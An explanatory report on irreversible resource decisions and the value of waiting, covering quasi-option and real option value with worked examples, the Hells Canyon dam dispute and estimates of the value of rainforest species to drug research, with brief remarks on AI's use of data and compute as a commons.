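# Irreversible resource use and the value of waiting, from dams and helium to AI's use of compute, data and attention

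## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

Economists call a choice irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it would cost more than it is worth. Clearing an old forest for farmland is a common example. The owner can estimate the income from crops fairly well, but it may take years of research to learn what the standing forest, with its unstudied species, is worth. If it turns out to be worth more than the farmland, an owner who has already cleared it cannot get it back. Since the 1970s, natural-resource economists have worked out when the possibility of such a loss is a reason to wait, and how strong a reason it is.

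The usual cost-benefit test compares the expected benefits of clearing the forest now with those of keeping it for good, and favours whichever is larger. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of an OECD cost-benefit manual, gives a numerical example that shows what this test leaves out. An owner leaves the forest standing for one period and learns its value in the meantime. Clearing it late yields a total of 140 whatever the forest's value, while keeping it yields 320 if the value is high and 60 if it is low. The owner who waited can therefore keep the forest and get 320 if the value is high, or clear it and get 140 if the value is low. An owner who had committed to preservation at the start would get only 60 if the value was low, and one who had cleared at the start could never get the 320. The usual test compares only those two commitments, so it omits the flexible plan, which may be worth more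 than either.

Several writers raise a similar worry about artificial intelligence, whose developers use computing capacity, public data and human attention. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, compares training AI models on shared knowledge to the enclosure of English common land between about 1600 and 1800, when landowners turned shared fields into private property. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) objects that AI developers tend to treat shared online resources as free and endlessly exploitable. The comparison with land is loose, however, because grazing leaves less grass for the next herd, whereas a text remains intact after a company copies it, as Williams acknowledges. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that copying a dataset does not diminish it, but classes the most advanced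 computing capacity as highly rival, meaning that one user's share leaves less for others. The value of waiting may well differ, then, from one of these resources to the next.

### The two-period model

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher began the formal work with *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in certain important cases, lower its net benefits and so justify some restriction. Claude Henry published a related argument the same year about what he named the "irreversibility effect": someone who expects better information later should be more cautious today about choices that can't be undone. The claim has exceptions, notably when caution itself requires spending that can't be recovered. Michael Hanemann later restated the argument in clearer notation and related it to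 the value of information in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989).

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reduces the problem to two periods and one irreversible project. In the first period the decision maker either goes ahead or holds back. Going ahead cannot be undone in the second period, but a decision maker who holds back can still go ahead then. Between the two periods the decision maker learns θ, an initially unknown quantity that might be the value of the ecosystem or the return on an investment.

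Write x₁ and x₂ for the choices in the two periods, with 1 for going ahead and 0 for holding back. Welfare is u₁(x₁) in the first period and u₂(x₁, x₂, θ) in the second, with the second amount discounted to today. E stands for the expected value, the average over all possible θ weighted by their probabilities. Four quantities then matter:

- Going ahead now: V(now) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]
- Never going ahead: V(never) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]
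- Holding back, with the second choice made on today's information: V(later) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Holding back, learning θ, and only then choosing: V(learn) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

Here "max" means the better of x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The last two lines differ only in the order of "max" and "E", and the argument depends on that order. Without new information, a decision maker picks one plan for all values of θ and gets its average result. Someone who will learn θ before choosing can pick the best plan for each value, and the average of those results is never smaller than the average from any single plan.

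The rest of the theory uses three terms, each defined as a difference between these quantities. Net present value (NPV) is the gain from acting now rather than never. Simple option value (SOV) is the value of still being able to act later, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Quasi-option value (QOV) is the extra value of waiting that comes from using what one learns in the next choice.

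- NPV = V(now) − V(never)
- SOV = V(later) − V(never)
- QOV = V(learn) − V(later)

Adding SOV and QOV to V(never) gives V(learn), the full value of waiting. Adding NPV to V(never) gives V(now). Acting now is therefore strictly better only if

NPV > QOV + SOV.

The usual test, NPV > 0, assigns no value to waiting. That is correct if the project must be undertaken now or never. If it can be postponed, acting today gives up the chance to act later with better knowledge, and the test should subtract the value of that chance.

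SOV deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can justify waiting even when nobody learns anything. According to the OECD chapter, delay is worthwhile only if it brings information. This is right for a project whose terms stay the same, since delay without learning just postpones the benefit. But some projects improve with time, and if a resource will predictably sell for a much higher price next year, SOV alone can exceed NPV.

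Fisher and Hanemann (1989) stress in *Option Value* that none of this requires a dislike of risk. They assume that benefits rise in proportion to the amount of land developed, so the best choice is to develop all of the land or none of it. Under that assumption, they prove that the prospect of learning never makes full development in the first period more attractive. They do not prove this for the general case, and Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when a decision maker can choose any amount of development.

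Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, cites Arrow and Fisher in arguing that AI systems built to maximise expected value will commit too early when actions are irreversible. This is true of the systems Li describes, which treat each decision as a one-off calculation. It is not true of all expected-value reasoning, because V(learn) is itself an expected value. A planner who works through both periods and allows for what the first will reveal waits exactly when waiting is better. The OECD chapter draws the corresponding conclusion for cost-benefit studies, that QOV is the gain from following a better decision procedure rather than another benefit of the forest to be added to timber and tourism.

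### A project that costs 1 and returns 4 or nothing

Traeger's main example of the rule is a project that costs 1 and is equally likely to return 4 or 0. The decision maker learns which before the second period. Doing nothing yields zero. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, converts second-period amounts into today's, so with β = 0.9, a gain of 1 next period counts as 0.9 now.

| Plan | If the return is 4 | If the return is 0 | Expected value today |
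|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Act next period, whatever happens | 3β | −β | β |
| Wait, learn, then act only if the return is 4 | 3β | 0 | 3β/2 |

The first row gives NPV = 1, so the project passes the usual test. The second gives SOV = β. The third row is β/2 higher than the second, and this difference is QOV. Waiting is better when SOV + QOV exceeds NPV, which here means β + β/2 > 1, or β > 2/3.

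A discount factor of 2/3 corresponds to a discount rate of 50 per cent per period. If the answer arrives within a year, only a very impatient decision maker would go ahead at once. If it takes ten years, the threshold is only about 4 per cent a year, an ordinary rate for many investments. So a project worth postponing for a short study may not be worth postponing for a long one.

In this example, QOV is the loss that the decision maker avoids by waiting, which is an even chance of losing 1 one period from now. It doesn't depend on the size of the good outcome. When Traeger lowers the good return from 4 to 2, NPV and SOV both fall to zero but QOV stays at β/2, so waiting is better at any positive discount factor. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if resolving it might change the decision. If the returns were instead 3 or 1, NPV would again be 1 and the future would still be uncertain, but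 QOV would be zero, because even the worse outcome covers the cost and no news could make the project a mistake.

For the same reason, a positive QOV does not by itself justify waiting. With β = 0.5, QOV is 0.25 and SOV is 0.5. Their sum, 0.75, is less than the NPV of 1, so the project should go ahead today. Fisher and Hanemann describe QOV as a conditional value of information, meaning the value of the news to someone who has kept the choice open, since the news has no value to someone who rightly acts at once.

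### Real option value and an older namesake

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck approached the problem from finance in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Their measure, real option value, is the extra value of being able to act now or later, compared with having to act now or never. In the notation above, it is the larger of V(now) and V(learn), minus the larger of V(now) and V(never). QOV measures only the benefit of learning, while real option value counts all the gains and losses from waiting, including the profit that the decision maker gives up by not acting today. In Traeger's example, it equals 3β/2 − 1 when that number is positive and zero otherwise. With β = 0.9, real option value is 0.35 and QOV is 0.45. Real option value becomes positive when β rises above 2/3, which is also when QOV and SOV together exceed NPV, so both approaches lead to the same decision.

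*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. The price of a widget is 200 now and will change permanently to either 300 or 100 next period, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10 per cent. Building today has an NPV of 600. Waiting a period and building only if the price has risen is worth 773, even though the firm forgoes the first sale. The difference, 173, is the real option value. QOV is 227, which is again the avoided loss, or half of what the firm would lose, in today's money, by owning the factory at a price of 100.

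For some years economists took real option value and quasi-option value (QOV) to be the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, offered a proof that they were equivalent. Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the proof relied on a faulty inequality, and Fisher conceded the point. The confusion persists in the OECD chapter, which cites Traeger's distinction between the measures but ends by treating them as one. The difference matters to anyone reading an applied study, because a positive real option value means it is better to wait, while a positive QOV may not.

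Tewari (2026), a venture investor, applies the idea to AI in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which models a firm deciding whether to install an AI system today at a cost it cannot recover. If the installed system could absorb only a small share of later improvements, faster expected progress can strengthen the case for waiting. The result is theoretical, and the model leaves out competitors, so it does not account for customers a firm might lose to rivals while it waits.

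Burton Weisbrod used the phrase "option value" before either group. In 1964 he applied it to the amount people might pay, beyond the expected value of using a good, to keep it available, such as a park they may never visit. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reports that later research traced this extra amount to risk aversion, making it a kind of insurance premium against being unable to get the good later. Weisbrod's option value doesn't require anyone to learn anything or revise a plan, and Fisher notes that it can be positive or negative. QOV and real option value can never be negative, and both arise even for a decision maker who is indifferent to risk. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish the concepts, though many later authors dropped it.

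Estimates of QOV for real resources are scarce and mixed. Fisher and Hanemann studied a partly hypothetical case, a tract in Mexico where a wild perennial relative of corn grows. They gave preservation only a one-in-four chance of any future benefit and put its expected future value at $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. QOV still came to $0.328 billion, so development should begin at once only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which QOV justified more conservation but mattered less than ordinary valuation problems, such as accounting for the forests' benefits to people abroad. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, where the implied price of giving up a year's chance to learn exceeded 75 per cent of the average amount respondents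 would pay for the improvement. With such a small sample, the percentage is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it suggests that people take the chance to learn into account.

### Six premises to check in each case

The model's conclusion depends on conditions that may hold for a forest or a factory without anyone noticing them, but may not hold for an hour of computing or a web page. The checklist below, compiled for this report, collects stated and unstated assumptions from the works above and is used to assess the later cases.

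1. The use is rival. One use leaves less of the resource for others, or for the same user later. Without rivalry, today's use destroys nothing and there is no better use to protect. The premise can fail for a resource and hold for what sustains it: Garrido-Merchán points out that copying leaves a dataset whole, while the work of curating, hosting and documenting it draws on limited labour and equipment.

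2. What is unused today can be used later. This is true of a stock, such as helium in an underground reservoir. It is false of a flow, such as an hour of computing time, which is gone at the end of the hour whether or not anyone used it. Leaving a pure flow idle gives the decision maker nothing to choose about next period. SOV and QOV are then both zero, and the usual NPV test is correct after all.

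3. The choice is irreversible. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time does not run backwards, so the word needs a narrower meaning to be of use. Graham-Tomasi supplies one by degrees: a position is more flexible if a decision maker can reach more other positions from it at a given cost. Extracting an exhaustible resource lies at the rigid extreme. A cleared forest lies somewhat short of it, since a secondary forest may grow back with different ecological features. Where reversal is cheap, the person who acted early can respond to news almost as well as the person who waited.

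4. Future values are uncertain. If everyone already knows what each use will be worth, there is nothing to find out and QOV is zero. SOV may remain, as with a resource whose price will predictably rise.

5. Waiting brings information. Fisher and Hanemann assume that learning does not depend on development: research reveals whether a wild plant is useful, and bulldozing its habitat does not. If people can learn only by acting, holding back yields no QOV, and a small early step may be worth more than patience.

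6. Whoever waits keeps the option. Traeger's model has a single decision maker, and nobody else can take the project in the meantime. Under open access, where nobody can exclude others, that protection is missing. Suppose that β is 0.9 in Traeger's example, so that waiting is worth 1.35 and acting now is worth 1. Add a chance that somebody else takes the project first and leaves nothing. Once that chance exceeds about 26 per cent, the decision maker does better by acting at once, however valuable the information would have been.

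## The Hells Canyon dams and the value of a river left alone

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is one of the deepest gorges in North America. Its narrow walls and strong flow also suit it to hydroelectric dams. Nobody could build one there without a licence from the Federal Power Commission, so the government could wait without losing the site. A dam would flood the canyon for good, but the government could leave the river alone and still approve a dam later. Around 1970, economists used the case to show that a cost-benefit study can give the wrong answer if the value of each use is assumed to stay the same.

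### The licence and the Supreme Court

By 1967 the utility Idaho Power had finished three dams in the canyon. Banzhaf (2016), in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics*, traces the dispute over another dam, proposed for a downstream site at High Mountain Sheep. Pacific Northwest Power, a consortium of four private utilities, proposed it in 1957. A public power agency from Washington State applied for a competing licence, and the Department of the Interior later argued that the federal government should build the dam. In 1964 the Commission confirmed its choice of the consortium.

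The lawsuit that followed was mainly about who should build the dam, but in *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967) the U.S. Supreme Court also asked whether it should be built at all. Salmon and steelhead trout pass through this stretch to spawn, and the Commission had conceded that a high dam would probably damage the runs. The Interior Department had argued that the region wouldn't need the power until at least 1972. Yet the Commission had never found that delaying the dam, or not building it, would be against the public interest. The justices voted six to two to send the case back and told the Commission to consider wild rivers, wildlife and other sources of power. Their opinion cited a forecast that nuclear energy might meet about a third of total energy needs by the end of the century, in which case the dam's power could matter much less than its supporters assumed.

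### Cheaper power but no second canyon

When the Commission reopened the case, it heard from John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. He had already assessed dams in Hells Canyon in a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, which treated the beauty of wilderness as outside economics. He abandoned that view in "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). As Banzhaf recounts, Krutilla argued that many people value the mere existence of a wild landscape, so destroying it is an economic cost.

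The same article introduced an asymmetry between the two uses of a wild river: technology keeps making power cheaper to generate, but it cannot produce another canyon. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, point out that a household gets the same use from a kilowatt-hour whether it comes from falling water, coal or a nuclear reactor. As the alternatives become cheaper, a dam saves less money. A wild canyon has few close substitutes and its supply is fixed, so its value rises if more people want to visit and have more money to spend.

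Economists measure the benefit of a hydroelectric dam by how much less its power costs than power from the best alternative. At Hells Canyon, that alternative was a thermal plant, which makes steam by burning fuel or using nuclear heat. A dam's technology is largely fixed once it is built, but utilities replace thermal plants after about 30 years and run their newest, most efficient plants the hardest. Krutilla and Cicchetti report that the cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5 per cent a year over the previous two decades, and they assumed technical progress of 4 per cent a year in their main calculation.

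This adjustment lowered the gross value of the dam's power by only 5 to 10 per cent, but it cut the dam's net value by about half because thermal power and the dam's power were close in cost. If thermal power costs 100 and the dam's power costs 90, the dam saves 10. If the cost of thermal power then falls by 5, the saving halves.

### The break-even method

Putting a full price on the canyon would have meant valuing things that nobody knew how to measure, including rare scientific material with unknown future uses. Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, instead calculated how large the benefit of preservation would have to be in its first year for the wild river to be worth as much as the dam. They could then compare this threshold with the benefits they were able to estimate.

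A simplified version shows why growth matters so much. Suppose that a benefit is b next year, grows at a constant rate g for ever, and is discounted at a rate r that is higher than g. Its value today is

b/(1 + r) + b(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + … = b/(r − g).

For the river to match a dam worth D, its benefit in the first year must therefore be D × (r − g). If the dam is worth $10 million and r is 8 per cent, the first year's benefit must be $800,000 if benefits never grow. If they grow by 5 per cent a year, $300,000 is enough.

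The formula also works for benefits that shrink. A dam that saves $1 million in its first year, and 2 per cent less each year after that, is worth $1 million/(0.08 + 0.02), or $10 million. A river whose annual benefit starts at $300,000 and grows by 5 per cent a year is also worth $10 million, although its benefit takes more than 17 years to catch up with the dam's.

As g approaches r, the required first-year benefit falls towards zero. If g equalled or exceeded r for ever, any benefit, however small, would outweigh the value of any dam. No real benefit can keep growing that fast, because a canyon holds only so many people before crowding spoils the visit, and visitors cannot spend more than they earn.

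Fisher and colleagues had to deal with this because their starting growth rate was well above their discount rate of 9 per cent. They assumed that the number of visits people wanted to make would grow by 10 per cent a year, and the amount they would pay for a given number of visits by 5 per cent, which together imply growth of about 15 per cent a year. They also assumed that the canyon would reach its capacity after 20 years, and from then on they counted only the visits it could take without crowding. Growth in demand for visits would also slow to the rate of population growth by year 50. With the number of visits capped, the canyon's benefits would eventually grow by about 5 per cent a year, which is below the discount rate. As a check, the economists worked out the implied price per visit at the end of the period. Relative to incomes, it was equivalent to a fee of about $10 in their own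 day.

On these assumptions, each dollar of first-year benefit from preservation was worth $172.35 in total. The dam was worth $13.809 million, so preservation needed a first-year benefit of only $80,122 to match it.

The estimated recreation benefit was $895,000, about 11 times the threshold. Fishing and other riverside recreation accounted for $420,000 of this, hunting in the canyon for $185,000, and the harm to hunting that would continue after the dam was built for $290,000. These figures were rough. The economists took state and federal agencies' visitor counts from 1969, projected them to 1976, and multiplied them by assumed values, such as $5 for a day on the river, without studying what visitors to the canyon would pay. But even if the estimate was ten times too high, the benefit would still have exceeded the threshold.

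### How much of the result comes from growth

The margin looks less secure if each change is considered separately. At a discount rate of 9 per cent, a dam worth $13.809 million is worth the same as a constant benefit of about $1.24 million a year for ever. That gives a middle step between the usual test and the economists' own:

| Assumption | First-year preservation benefit needed |
|---|---|
| Neither use changes in value | About $2.9 million |
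| Thermal power gets cheaper | About $1.24 million |
| Thermal power gets cheaper and the canyon's benefits grow | $80,122 |

The recreation estimate of $895,000 passes only the last test. If recreation is the only benefit counted, cheaper thermal power was not enough to justify preservation. The canyon's benefits also had to grow. In the simple formula, steady growth of about 2.5 per cent a year would have sufficed, much less than the economists assumed.

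Fisher and colleagues varied their assumptions, and the threshold never rose above $147,422 in any of the combinations in their main table. But the slowest growth they tried there was still fast, with visits rising by 7.5 per cent a year and willingness to pay by 4 per cent. If they had assumed no growth, the threshold would have exceeded the recreation estimate at all three of their discount rates.

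The discount rate made little difference to the threshold, which was $70,363 at 8 per cent and $80,888 at 10 per cent. A higher rate reduces the value of the river's distant benefits, but it also reduces the value of the dam, which fell from $18.54 million to $9.861 million. Growth in willingness to pay affects only the river's value, so it changed the threshold more. Raising that growth from 4 to 6 per cent, with the discount rate at 9 per cent, cut the threshold from $115,008 to $51,700.

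Later visitor numbers offer a rough check on the growth assumption. The economists expected riverside use to start at 84,000 visitor days and grow by 10 per cent a year for 20 years, to reach about 565,000. Powell (2023), in *Hells Canyon Is Preserved as a National Recreation Area*, reports tens of thousands of visitors a year. One visitor can account for several visitor days, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they do not suggest growth on that scale.

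### The cost of other power in 1975

The Commission never made a final decision on the dam. It was still working on an environmental impact statement when Congress passed *Public Law 94-199* (1975), which created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area, protected the river below the existing dams and barred the Commission from licensing new ones there. President Gerald Ford signed the bill on December 31, 1975. The protected area covered about 662,000 acres, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976).

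By then, events had begun to test the other half of Krutilla's asymmetry. *S. 322* (Cannon, 1975), a memorandum advising Ford to sign the bill, came with comments from the agencies involved. The Commission wanted a veto and had warned earlier that year of a power shortage in the region. The power companies had proposed a scaled-down development that would produce as much energy each year as 11 million barrels of oil. They estimated that a coal plant of similar output would cost about $500 million more to build.

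The companies had an interest in a high figure, and their scheme was not identical to the one the economists had studied, but the gap is too large to ignore. At $172.35 for each dollar of first-year benefit, the recreation estimate of $895,000 makes the wild canyon worth about $154 million. If the extra cost of coal had been even half the companies' figure, the dam would have been worth more than the recreation it destroyed.

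Krutilla's claim that alternatives to a dam keep getting cheaper is therefore an empirical assumption that can fail for years at a time. The economists estimated the rate of progress from power stations built between 1950 and 1968, and they acknowledged that future technology would be different. Nuclear power never supplied the share of energy predicted in the forecast that the Supreme Court cited. The fall in the cost of solar and wind power fits Krutilla's claim much better, but it came decades later.

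The calculation also left out the carbon dioxide emissions that hydropower avoids. Burning 11 million barrels of oil releases nearly 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Even at $1 a tonne, avoiding those emissions would have been worth about five times the first-year recreation estimate. The actual saving would have depended on what was built instead of the dam. The Federal Energy Administration named nuclear power and coal as alternatives, and a nuclear plant would have avoided most of the same emissions. The calculation also omitted effects that would have strengthened the case for leaving the river alone, including the canyon's existence value and the loss of migrating fish outside the immediate area. The 1972 result is therefore best read as a comparison of power and recreation only.

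### Growth in value and the value of learning

Growth can justify preservation even if the future is certain. Fisher and colleagues showed that it may be right to leave land undeveloped, even when development would be profitable today, if the owner would soon want to undo the development and could not. They also concluded that if the dam's advantage would only shrink, it should be built immediately or never. They argued for preservation because the dam had a negative NPV once the loss of the canyon was included, not because waiting would provide new information.

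Quasi-option value (QOV), the gain from learning before choosing, is separate. Suppose that a wild river will provide benefits worth $400,000 next year and the discount rate is 8 per cent. If those benefits never grow, the river is worth $5 million. If they grow for ever at either 2 or 5 per cent a year, with equal odds, the river is worth either $6.67 million or $13.33 million. The average is $10 million, twice the value without growth. If a dam is also worth $10 million, whether someone builds it now or next year, its NPV after subtracting the lost value of the river is zero.

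If the planner will learn the growth rate within a year, waiting is better than building now. The planner will keep the river if growth turns out to be 5 per cent and build the dam if it turns out to be 2 per cent. In the second case, the planner gains $10 million and gives up a river then worth $6.8 million, for a net gain of $3.2 million. The quasi-option value (QOV) is what an even chance of that gain a year from now is worth today, about $1.48 million. If the planner had known from the start that growth would be 5 per cent, QOV would have been zero, but the river would still have been worth keeping.

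The Hells Canyon calculation did not estimate QOV. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not measured, and said they did not need it because the value of recreation alone exceeded the threshold. Fisher and colleagues noted that a decision to preserve the canyon could be revised if energy costs stopped falling. Information about energy costs fits the model of Fisher and Hanemann because people can get it without flooding the canyon.

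However, the news is useful only if someone can act on it. The ban on new dams, in *16 U.S.C. Chapter 1*, is still in force. Congress could repeal it, so the option to build remains, but using it now requires a new law as well as a licence. That makes it harder to respond to news that favours building, which reduces the quasi-option value of having left the river alone.

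## Rainforest species and the price of an unknown future use

Economists could count the people who came to fish and hunt at Hells Canyon, but nobody can count the future users of a rainforest plant that no chemist has tested. Conservationists argued for keeping such plants because any species lost might have held a cure. Doctors treat leukaemia with medicines from the rosy periwinkle of Madagascar, and the bark of the Pacific yew yielded the cancer drug taxol. Simpson (1997), in *Biodiversity Prospecting*, reports that nearly 25 per cent of prescription medicines in the United States contain active ingredients from plants.

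Some conservationists hoped that bioprospecting, the search for commercially useful chemicals in wild organisms, would pay for protecting forests. In the best-known deal, the drug company Merck paid Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute $1 million up front for access to samples, according to Simpson and Sedjo in *Valuing Biodiversity*. Whether such payments could save much forest depends on how much a drug company would lose if one more species disappeared.

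### The value of the last species

In *Valuing Biodiversity for Use in Pharmaceutical Research*, Simpson, Sedjo and Reid (1996) calculated an upper bound on that loss, which they called the value of the "marginal species". Several earlier studies had multiplied the chance that a species would yield a product by the average value of a product. Simpson and Craft (1996) point out in *The Social Value of Using Biodiversity in New Pharmaceutical Product Research* that this method ignores competition between products from different species.

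Suppose that a company wants a drug for one disease and tests species one at a time. Each species has the same small chance p of containing the drug, whatever the other tests show. The first success is worth V and ends the search. A second success adds nothing, much as tea adds little for someone who wants caffeine and already has coffee. If there are n species, the last one matters only if the other n − 1 all fail and it succeeds. It therefore adds

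V × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table shows the result when V is $1 billion, p is 1 in 1,000 and tests cost nothing.

| Number of species | Value of the whole collection | Average per species | Value of the last species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $95 million | $952,000 | $906,000 |
| 1,000 | $632 million | $632,000 | $368,000 |
| 10,000 | $999.95 million | $100,000 | $45 |

With 100 species, the search will probably fail, so each extra species adds substantial value. With 10,000, about ten should contain the drug, and the company is almost certain to find one. The collection is then worth nearly the full $1 billion, but losing one species reduces its value by only $45. The average value of $100,000 per species greatly overstates that loss.

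The same mistake is easy to make with pollinators. Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services* cites an estimate that a southeastern blueberry bee may pollinate $20 worth of blueberries in her lifetime. If other bees would have visited the same flowers, losing her would barely reduce the crop.

The last species is worth more when useful chemicals are rarer, but only up to a point. With 10,000 species, reducing p to 1 in 10,000 raises the value of the last species to about $36,800, because another species is less likely to contain the same drug. Reducing p further, to 1 in a million, lowers the value to $990, because the last species is then very unlikely to contain a useful chemical. The value peaks at about V/(2.7n), when p equals 1/n, so the last of 10,000 species is worth no more than about $36,800 whatever p is.

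### From a species to a hectare

Landowners clear hectares rather than species, so the estimate needs a second step. Costello and Ward later reconstructed the whole calculation in *Search, bioprospecting, and biodiversity conservation* (2006). Simpson and colleagues assumed 250,000 plant species, a payoff of $450 million for a success and a cost of $3,600 per test. They set p at 0.000012, or about 1 in 83,000, which gives the highest value once the cost of testing is included.

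On these figures, testing one more species brings an expected profit of $1,800, but the company will need to test it only if all the others fail, which has a probability of about 5 per cent. The species is therefore worth about $90 to a single search. If there are 10.52 searches a year for ever and the discount rate is 10 per cent, its total value across all searches is about $9,400.

Clearing one hectare rarely wipes out a whole species. Biologists often estimate that the number of species in a habitat grows with the fourth root of its area, so halving the area eliminates about 16 per cent of the species. Western Ecuador had 8.75 plant species found nowhere else for every 1,000 hectares of remaining forest. By this rule, preserving one more hectare there saves about 0.0022 of a species, worth about $21.

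That was the highest figure among 18 threatened habitats with unusually many unique species. A table in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Value of Forest Ecosystems* puts southwestern Sri Lanka at $16.80 a hectare, Madagascar at $6.90 and the California Floristic Province at 20 cents. These are one-off sums rather than annual rents. Simpson and Craft mention that land in southwestern Sri Lanka could sell for tens of thousands of dollars a hectare.

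The estimates cover only the value of species to drug research, and Simpson stresses that there are also ecological, aesthetic and ethical reasons to protect them. Even the value to drug research could be higher, because the estimates include a company's profits but not what patients gain beyond the price they pay. They also assign no value to a second drug for the same disease, although it may suit some patients better.

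Simpson and Craft built a model that includes both. They placed patients and drugs at points around a circle, and a drug helps a patient more the closer together they are. A new drug then has some value even if others exist, and the value of one more species falls much more slowly as the number of species grows. They estimated the value of the marginal species at about $33,000 and that of a hectare in Western Ecuador at $2,888. Part of the increase comes from their discount rate of 3 per cent, which makes a constant income worth more than three times as much as a rate of 10 per cent would.

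The $33,000 estimate is also sensitive to rounding. Simpson and Craft estimated the industry's future profits, before research costs, at $4 trillion and its research costs at $1.5 trillion, a ratio of 37.5 per cent, which they rounded to a third. Using the unrounded ratio would halve the value of a species. Even with the rounded ratio, they found that losing a quarter of all species would cost drug research about $111 billion, less than half of 1 per cent of one year's world output.

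### Searching the best leads first

The simple model treats every species as equally promising. Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that no company searches that way. Many plants have evolved chemical defences because they cannot escape insects, so a fern that thrives among insects is a sensible place to look for a pesticide. One anticoagulant reached human trials after researchers had screened venom from only 70 species of snake. Companies were also markedly interested in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park, where the bacteria are unusually diverse.

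In *Investments in Biodiversity Prospecting and Incentives for Conservation* (1996), Simpson and Sedjo had already accepted that researchers test the most promising leads first, but they doubted that accounting for this would change their results much. Rausser and Small showed why it could.

Suppose that an unlimited number of ordinary plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a drug, and that each test costs $5,000. A company would need 1,000 tests on average, costing $5 million, to find a drug. Now suppose that healers in one valley use a plant that has a 1 in 100 chance. Testing it first costs $5,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of saving the $5 million, a benefit of $50,000 on average. Access to that plant is therefore worth $45,000, while one more ordinary plant is worth nothing because the supply is already unlimited.

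Rausser and Small call this extra value an *information rent*. It comes from the cost of searching, so it hardly depends on how much the drug will earn. Because the company in the example would eventually find a drug anyway, the plant is worth $45,000 whether the drug earns $1 billion or $10 billion. Cheaper testing makes the plant less valuable. If a test cost $500, the plant would be worth only $4,500.

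To see how large such rents might be, Rausser and Small divided the same 18 habitats into 1,000-hectare sites and assumed that a site's chance of yielding a drug was proportional to its density of unique plant species. They valued a hectare in Western Ecuador at $9,177, more than 400 times the earlier figure, and one in Madagascar at $2,961. They warned that plant density was only a stand-in for better clues and that the figures were not rigorous estimates. They also agreed with Simpson and colleagues that a species with no special promise is worth almost nothing to drug research. But if their figures were roughly right, drug companies might have paid to protect some of the richest forests.

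### What explains the gap

Costello and Ward tested the explanation directly. They kept all of Rausser and Small's other assumptions and had the company search the sites in random order. The value of a hectare in Western Ecuador fell only from $9,177 to $8,836. When the company searched the worst sites first, the value was still $8,455. The order of the search therefore accounted for about 4 per cent of the gap between the two studies. The rest came from other differences, which multiply together:

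| Difference in Rausser and Small's calculation | Effect on the value of a hectare in Western Ecuador |
|---|---|
| 39,605 plant species to search, not 250,000 | × 12.5 |
| Value grows in proportion to area, not with its fourth root | × 4 |
| 26.43 searches a year, not 10.52 | × 2.5 |
| Tests cost about $914 per species, not $3,600 | × 2.5 |
| A discounting error in the computer code | × 1.1 |
| Some sites are more promising than others | × 1.2 |
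| The company searches the best sites first | × 1.04 |

The dispute is mostly about how many substitutes scientists have, rather than how they search. Rausser and Small left out every plant outside the 18 habitats. With so few species to test, a search would fail about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the earlier study. Each site was therefore much more likely to hold the only source of a drug. That possibility made up about 93 per cent of the value of a hectare in Western Ecuador, and it does not depend on which site the company searches first.

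Information could still explain some of this. Costello and Ward acknowledge that knowledge might be very valuable if it let researchers rule out most of the world's plants. But Rausser and Small did not show that researchers had such knowledge, and a plant from anywhere could in principle yield a drug.

Neither study had justified its inputs in detail, so Costello and Ward gathered a range of values for each input from published research, government data and testing laboratories. Across all combinations of these values, a hectare in the richest habitat was worth $1.23 on average. The most favourable combination gave about $300. When they assumed that some species were far more promising than others and that the company tested the most promising first, the average rose to $14.

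This last result partly supports Rausser and Small. Prior knowledge made little difference in their own calculation, where substitutes were scarce, but it raised the value about elevenfold with hundreds of thousands of species to choose from. Information adds the most value, proportionally, when a resource is plentiful. Even so, a value of $14 a hectare will deter few landowners from clearing a forest.

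The companies' behaviour fits the low estimates better. Costello and Ward report that Merck invested less than $5 million in its Costa Rican venture, which had produced no major discovery that benefited both the company and conservation. The country's first such successes came in 2005, when another company, Diversa, announced two products from Costa Rican species, an enzyme for cotton manufacturing and a fluorescent protein.

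### Few substitutes or a good clue

Whole forests can be worth a lot even when the price of one more hectare is low. In the example with 10,000 species, losing one costs $45, but losing 9,000 costs about $368 million, because the search may then fail. Costello and Ward's estimates show the same pattern. If only the 150,371 plant species unique to the world's richest habitats survived, the average value of a hectare in the best of them would rise from $1.23 to $60. With 62,500 species left, it would be $700.

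A single owner who recalculated the value after each loss could stop clearing as it rose. But if thousands of landowners all rely on today's price, they may together destroy far more than any of them expects, and a higher price later will not bring the species back. Today's low price is still the relevant figure for a decision about one hectare.

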